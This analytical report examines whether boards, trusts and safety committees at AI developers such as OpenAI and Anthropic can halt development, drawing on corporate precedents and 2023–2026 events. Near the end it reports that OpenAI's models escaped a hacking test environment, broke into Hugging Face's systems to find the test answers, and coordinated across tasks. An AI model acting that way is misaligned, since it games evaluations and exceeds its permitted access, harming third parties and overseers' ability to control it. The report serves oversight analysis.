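State officials who supervise a foundation can also stop it from changing a company's course, and they may have their own reasons for doing so. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and uses the company's profits to fund a school for poor children, decided to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises charities there and was running for governor at the time, went to court because a sale might eliminate jobs in the town of Hershey. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that the failure of the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

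### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for left-wing campaigns, tried to protect its mission when Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and became its only shareholder. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the two sides divided power. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. An independent board looked after the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Nine of its 11 directors chose their own successors, so Unilever could not vote them out.

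The arrangement worked for about twenty years, with much private tension. The board later said that it objected in 2008 to a plan to close the factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If this is accurate, directors whom the owner could not remove halted one of management's plans.

In July 2021 the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever objected, and its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's went against the board's wishes by adding a sentence to the announcement saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live, so the licensee could not easily serve Israel without also serving the West Bank.

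At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The board sued Unilever and settled that December. In November 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and censoring the board's statements, including ones about the war in Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the board.

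Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025, and Ben & Jerry's went to the new Magnum Ice Cream Company. The protections for Ben & Jerry's board soon proved weak under the new owner. New bylaws limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, and this limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

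| What the 2000 agreement gave the board | What the owner did |
|---|---|
| Independent directors who choose their successors | Set a term limit and a code of conduct, after which all of them left |
| Power to block uses of the trademark that harm the brand | Transferred the Israeli business to the licensee |
| Main responsibility for the social mission | Kept control of the staff and website through the chief executive |
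| A say over charitable giving, guaranteed for ten years | Stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 2025 |

Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen accuses Magnum of trying to destroy the company's social values, as Alfred reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (2026). A 2025 audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation found conflicts of interest and poor financial control. Magnum has accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they are punishing her for supporting Palestinian rights.

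On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. They may still challenge the new rules on who can serve. The directors therefore had important powers under the contract but mostly could not enforce it in court.

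Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen thinks the company appointed them improperly. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The three may be quite independent, but they have seen what happened to their predecessors. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

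### Fried and Reiter's warning

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, see Ben & Jerry's as a warning about AI developers. They study companies that take money from investors and then let "guardians", people the investors did not choose, decide how much profit to give up for a mission. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit. They exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their owners' charitable work depends on profits, and Patagonia and Bosch because those two have no outside investors to harm.

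Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, since a company needs money from investors and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can measure how well a guardian serves humanity, so nobody can reward good work, and investors can't dismiss a guardian for bad work. Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger of guardians both harming investors and defeating their own mission.

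They think this happened twice. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but the licensee now has permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety, but he came back and most of them lost their seats. Several researchers known for their concern about safety later left. Fried was judging the result. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he was not calling these directors bad people or saying they did the wrong thing.

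A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change or end its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. They expect the trustees to push the company towards its mission but to back off before provoking most of the shareholders. OpenAI's investors have no such power, so Fried and Reiter think its structure could fail again, though probably not under its present directors. They predict that few other companies will copy the structure of either Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI.

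Their evidence on harm to investors is weaker than their account suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results in the same days. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever also made an unpopular bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. Nobody has separated the effects of these events, so the boycott's share of the loss is unknown. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

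Two failures are also weak evidence. Even if only 30% of such arrangements fail, two chosen at random would both fail 9% of the time (0.3² = 0.09). Fried and Reiter admit that guardians might work well elsewhere, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public fight.

The two cases also support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians lost because somebody else had more practical power. Unilever could hand over the Israeli business without the consent of Ben & Jerry's directors. OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. One could respond by weakening guardians further, so that they don't start fights they will lose, or by giving them a right to sue, independent funding and a plan for keeping the staff. Fried and Reiter's evidence doesn't show which would work better, and investors and the public may well prefer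 different answers.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little for safety, but they doubt that shareholders would use it when humanity is really at risk. This assumes that shareholders can recognize such a risk. At Boeing and HBOS they learned of the danger too late, and a warning about an AI model would probably come with the same uncertainty. If the trustees' directors thought a new model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster and most investors thought it had none, the investors could end the Trust in good faith.

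It also matters who controls the switch. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's founders could stop other investors from using it if they were willing to give up some profit. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the switch may protect the founders' judgment more than the investors' money.

According to an article on LexBlog, the people in charge matter more than the structure. When the American defence department put pressure on AI developers in February 2026, Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, although OpenAI had the most elaborate safeguards for its mission. However, a leader brave enough to resist a government may not want to halt the company's own strategy.

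## What the governing documents of AI developers allow

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who gets to say no if the company's commercial interests conflict with its commitment to safety. The formal answer is in charters, share terms, agreements with state officials and published safety policies. These documents establish who has authority, but authority is only one of the four conditions for a lasting halt. A charter doesn't show whether directors will hear of a danger or dare to act on it.

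### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

OpenAI adopted its current structure on 28 October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Either could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's nonprofit from giving up too much, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did over Hershey. California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Delaware's issued a statement of no objection, with conditions.

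The OpenAI Foundation kept its right to choose the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee also oversees model development, but the agreements mention a power to halt only releases. An assertive committee might argue that its power to require risk reduction lets it stop a training run, though the company might disagree.

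OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, so a director who votes to hold back a profitable model does not have to justify the cost to shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. But it can also be a reason to carry on, because a director may believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds such a system before a less careful rival does.

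The two boards overlap heavily. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Under the agreements, the SSC's chair may not join the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. The agreements also gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, counting Kolter, did not sit on the company's board.

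If all eight members of the Foundation's board vote, a motion needs five votes, so the two directors who do not also sit on the company's board would have to persuade three colleagues who do. On a motion to replace the company's whole board, those colleagues would be voting on their own seats. The SSC had four members at the time of the restructuring, so Kolter, the only one who was not also a director of the company, could not halt a release alone.

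Directors who serve both the Foundation and the company attend the company's meetings, so they know more about its models than a separate group of outsiders would. But they have usually approved the plans that the Foundation may later ask them to stop.

The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. If they neglect the mission, the main outside remedy is for an attorney general to act. OpenAI must tell both attorneys general before making major changes to its governance, but they could agree to loosen the terms. Fortune (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price.

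### OpenAI's rules for dangerous models

OpenAI's management has its own policy on when to stop, the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and it promised to halt further development until it had.

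At OpenAI, a staff group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decide whether the release goes ahead. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision. A release that the leaders approve proceeds unless directors step in, whereas the laboratory boards had to approve each project first.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

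In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 may encourage narrow frameworks, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

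Anthropic's owners have very different powers depending on which class of share they hold.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
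| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the general vote elects the other three directors. The founders' single share is enough to win that vote, however public shareholders vote.

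Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide a general vote if they agree, as long as all seven remain in the founders' company. If most of the founders can't agree, the votes from their share are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

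The special share greatly increases the founders' power. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million Class A shares before the offering, and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. Together they therefore owned about

7 × 240 million / (846.8 million / 0.05) ≈ 10%

of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

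But the founders can't rewrite the charter alone. Under Delaware law, most charter changes need approval from both the board and a majority of the shareholder vote. The founders and a board majority chosen by the Trust could therefore each block a change that the other wanted.

Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, by Zinner's figures, but their Class N shares give them no say in general votes. Their contracts may give them influence instead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which a long halt could cause Anthropic to miss. Zinner points out that suppliers' having contractual rights does not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

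### How the Trust could bring about a halt

The Trust cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. According to Popular AI, the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions, but the Trust would have to do this through the directors it chooses.

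Anthropic has to warn the Trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This interpretation of the charter in force before the offering comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The warning presumably gives the Trust's directors time to object. It also helps them learn what the company is planning, which the boards of many other companies have failed to do.

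The Trust has a majority on the board, with four of the seven seats, but it does not fully control one of them. If the trustees want to appoint the director in that seat, or to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a TechCrunch article.

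If the trustees wanted Anthropic to stop training a new model and all seven directors disagreed, the trustees could freely replace three of them, which would give the trustees three votes. The three directors whom the founders elect would vote to continue, so the result would depend on the seventh. The nominating committee can ask the staff to choose that director. Most employees own shares, and some could lose their jobs in a long halt. But some joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may understand the danger better than any trustee.

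Mowshowitz expects that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and this contested seat is one way they could do it. If the committee approved the trustees' choice, or the staff voted for it, four directors could order a halt over the founders' objections.

The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the Trust's directors a majority. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the Trust, resigned the next month. His seat was still vacant in late October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties, provided he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest. So Dario Amodei and the other two directors chosen by shareholders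 could have carried a vote to continue even if all the Trust's directors had opposed it. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority.

Money would not force Anthropic to restart immediately. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that it kept about $117 billion from the offering and the private share sale that accompanied it. Its contracts commit it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September. Even with no revenue at all, it could cover those payments about three and a half times over:

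(131 + 117) / 70.7 ≈ 3.5.

This leaves out salaries and other running costs. The total commitments also come to roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Directors could therefore afford to pause training for a few months much more easily than they could afford to stop competing to build more capable models.

### Who can remove the trustees or end the Trust

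The trustees fill vacancies among their five positions by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, according to Zinner. Anthropic says they also consult the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. A trustee who annoys the others could therefore lose the position fairly quickly, much as a dissenting director can in Warther's model.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four made their name in AI research, so they would probably depend on others to explain an alarming test result. But they have prominent careers elsewhere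 and don't need Anthropic's approval for their next job.

It is hard to establish how large a majority shareholders need to end the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier analysis of the charter, found that changing the Trust through the charter required shareholders to reach a special voting threshold and 75% of the board to agree. The analysis notes that the board requirement would protect the Trust well once the Trust elected most of the directors, but only against changes to the charter.

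A separate agreement also sets out how the Trust works. As of October 2026, the charter had no provision letting other shareholders override the Trust, and converting its special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement. At that point Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a voting agreement that might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. An earlier 85% rule may no longer apply, since Anthropic has changed its share classes.

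Whose votes count matters just as much. If the founders' special share counts in full, all other shareholders together have only 49.9% of the votes, so the founders can veto ending the Trust. If only shares with a claim on profits count, the founders have about 10%. Under an 85% rule, holders of just over 15% could block an attempt to end the Trust, so the founders would need support from other shareholders. Amazon's 14.6% would nearly be enough alone, if non-voting shares counted.

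### Critics of the Trust and the lawyers who designed it

John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, designed the Trust with David Berger and Amy Simmerman of Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also worked on Anthropic's share offering. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust's main purpose as strengthening the public benefit corporation, a corporate form that gives the public no vote. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

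The best-known criticism is the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It focuses on the shareholder power that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. The trustees would have little independence if shareholders needed only a fairly low majority to use this power, or if a few friendly investors held most of the votes. Outsiders could not rule out either possibility because Anthropic had not published the agreement.

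The designers call the shareholders' power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that the arrangement is experimental, and that the required majorities rise as the Trust gains power over the board. The shareholders' power is a reasonable safeguard against incompetent or eccentric trustees, since nobody else could dismiss them. Without it, investors might also have refused to fund a company whose directors answered indefinitely to five people they did not know.

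But investors can use the failsafe equally well against good trustees. They are most likely to want to use it when the trustees are about to cost them a great deal of money, as a halt to Anthropic's core strategy would. The designers' reply therefore explains why the power exists but doesn't show that the Trust could survive a serious conflict.

Another weakness is that those who can sue the trustees would mostly benefit if the trustees were too timid about safety. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children of the person who set them up, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The LTBT exists to serve a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Its designers instead gave the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

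The case for the Trust is stronger over a period of years, because its trustees can keep appointing directors who take safety seriously. Those directors may hire a different chief executive or question a plan before it becomes expensive to stop. The Trust also makes it harder for a founder to fill the board with friends. Still, Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) has a point in saying that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery," since the power to choose good directors doesn't establish when those directors should call a halt.

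### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a rule about when to pause training, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. The policy set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models become more powerful than its safeguards can handle. Supporters compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy binds the company to a mast.

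Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish regular reports on risk.

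Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. This could well be right, particularly if a rival is only weeks behind. But it makes the promise much weaker in a close race, because if three developers are roughly level, each can honestly believe that it is not in front, and none has to slow down.

The change also shows how little a company binds itself when it writes its own policy. Anthropic's leaders and board could replace the policy after 29 months. By then investors valued the company at about $380 billion, so it had far more to lose from a pause. A contract that required an outside body's consent to any change would have bound the company more tightly.

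Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 suggests a voluntary pause remains unlikely. He reports that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier development unless others do too. He also describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In the filing, Anthropic presents falling behind in this as a threat to its business. If self-improving AI turned out to be the main danger, the directors would have to stop the strategy Anthropic has just described to its new shareholders.

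### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large American developers have no outside body like the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines levels at which a model could become dangerous. In the original version, Google promised to pause further deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model approached such a level before the safeguards were ready. Internal councils appointed by Google's management review the evidence.

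Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 goes further on paper. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company promises to stop developing it. If the model would merely make a catastrophe significantly easier, Meta promises not to release it until the risk is lower. Senior managers decide which case applies, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of the directors who supervise them.

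Microsoft promised in its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its investors could replace the whole board at an annual meeting, though none of them has a duty to put safety first.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, was once a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the legal form is similar to Delaware's, but it had given up that status by May 2024. Its Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, includes temporarily shutting down a system in an emergency. Because Elon Musk controls SpaceX, nobody inside the company can force a halt he opposes and expect it to last.

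| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Who can stop a release | Who can stop training | Who can remove those who choose the directors | What outsiders can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Management, the company's board or the SSC | Management or the company's board; the SSC's power is unclear | Nobody directly; attorneys general can go to court | Some agreements with investors |
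| Anthropic | The LTBT, with a possible staff vote on one seat | Management or the board | Management or the board | Other trustees, by not renewing a term; a large majority of shareholders can end the Trust | The trust and voting agreements, as of early October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | Management or Alphabet's board | The same | Nobody, while the founders keep their votes | Detailed rules of its safety councils |
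| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Management or the board | The same | Nobody, while he keeps his votes | Detailed internal procedures |
| Microsoft | Shareholders generally | Management or the board | The same | Nobody; shareholders can sell | Detailed internal procedures |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Management or the board | The same | Nobody, while he keeps his votes | Detailed internal procedures |

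Regardless of their governing documents, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would find it easier to stop frontier AI because they earn large profits from advertising, software and other businesses. A board that did so would still have a company to run, as General Motors did after it gave up robotaxis. Shareholders would be furious, but staff in other divisions would keep their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have more elaborate safeguards, but their directors would be voting to halt nearly everything the company does.

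## OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. A committee of directors has since delayed some of the company's models. In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model it had planned to release within weeks. It has not disclosed whether its managers or its directors made those decisions.

### Five days in November 2023

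At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed no duty to investors. Three directors had left earlier in the year, which reduced the board to six. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo (who runs Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). The three outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever supplied it.

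Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move towards profit, some months before it went to trial. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He had also sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying persistently and setting executives against one another. Many of its examples came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo was mainly about Altman's honesty as a manager, not the frightening scientific breakthrough that early press reports had speculated about.

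On Friday 17 November the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company that evening. The directors' public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

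On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or with the company's safety practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Meanwhile, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he disliked the idea and that practical obstacles soon ended it.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the two sides could not agree on who would replace the directors. That night the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

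By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but without a board seat for the time being. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the three-member board, joined by the economist Larry Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair.

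Employees had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Few buyers would have paid that for a company without Altman or most of its researchers. Many employees also liked Altman, and the directors had given them no convincing reason to side against him. Nobody can tell from the signatures how much each motive mattered.

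### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's board clearly did not meet the last of the four conditions for a lasting halt. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, investors could not vote them out, and they were willing to act, at least until Sutskever changed his mind. But OpenAI needed its staff and Microsoft's computers, and once the staff and Microsoft were ready to go on without the board, it could do very little with its legal power.

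The directors had also struggled to get the information they needed. Toner said in 2024 that the board first heard about ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that in one such case he told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

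Toner has defended the secrecy as well. The directors believed that if Altman had any warning he would do everything he could to undermine them, so they told almost nobody. They may have been right about Altman, but they also had nobody ready to support them on Friday afternoon. They could have prepared a list of examples for the staff, or found out what Microsoft would do. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which was a bad misjudgment of his colleagues.

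The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They criticised the directors for acting in haste, without making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's answer. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

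That May, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they had come to believe a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for governments to regulate AI. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the investigation did not support the former directors' account. Both sides were judging their own conduct to some extent, since the new directors owed their seats to Altman's return.

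Even if the dismissal had held, it might not have changed OpenAI's core strategy. The directors replaced a chief executive they did not trust, and none of them announced a plan to slow down. Shear had publicly argued for much slower AI development. But when he took the job, he said that Altman's removal was not about a specific disagreement over safety and that the board supported selling OpenAI's models. The merger would have had less effect on whether the next model was built than on who built it.

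### What the Safety and Security Committee has delayed

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began as a much weaker body than it is now. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five of the company's technical leaders. Altman left the committee later that year, when Zico Kolter became chair, in a change meant to make it more independent.

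The 2025 restructuring confirmed the SSC's power over releases. A week later, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter, for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, whether the committee had ever used that power. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

Kolter did answer in court, testifying at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. He also testified that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring.

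This is the best public evidence that a body inside an AI developer has made management wait. Kolter was under oath, and critics of the company count the two requests as proof that the power is real. The delays caused by requests for data require no confrontation. If a release cannot go ahead until the committee finishes its review, a director with doubts can ask another question. Judging by Warther's model, a director will probably find this much easier than voting against colleagues.

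The absence of pushback is harder to interpret. It may show that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything they badly minded. A short delay is fairly cheap. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $515 million a week. If a new model would raise that by 10% (an invented figure), a week's delay costs about

$515 million × 0.1 ≈ $52 million,

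and the older models keep selling in the meantime. The November 2023 directors met no resistance until they threatened something that employees and investors valued far more.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long or for what reason. It is also unclear whether the committee's decisions made any difference, since managers might have delayed the models anyway. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the board resolution that sets out its scope, and has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision.

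### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability when they got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, staff noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and had resumed the tests by 7 July. The break-in followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

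It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier events. If nobody did, it could not have acted on them. Even if it knew, its power to halt a release would not have covered one of the models involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. For that model, the SSC would have had to rely on its less certain power over development.

The committee's role after the incident is better documented. OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. Outside specialists took part, including the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI also shut down the prototype and blocked its researchers from accessing it, but did not say who ordered this.

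### The first pause in training

After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained on 18 August.

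On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it planned to release soon, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

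OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework had promised more than this. It committed the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI did stop a lot of work, but it wrote the safeguards during the emergency and let individual projects restart as each one met them. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had still not updated the framework when it restarted its largest run on 28 August. The restart arguably followed the purpose of the rule, since new safeguards came first. But the people writing the standard also decided when they had met it, and they were waiting to get back to work.

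Altman presented the pause as the company's own decision and told reporters that no single event had caused it. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, researchers had seen capabilities grow faster than expected and had found varying degrees of "misalignment", or behaviour that departs from what developers intend. The announcements of 7 and 18 August do not mention the SSC. On this evidence the pause was voluntary, although it followed a serious accident that had publicly embarrassed the company.

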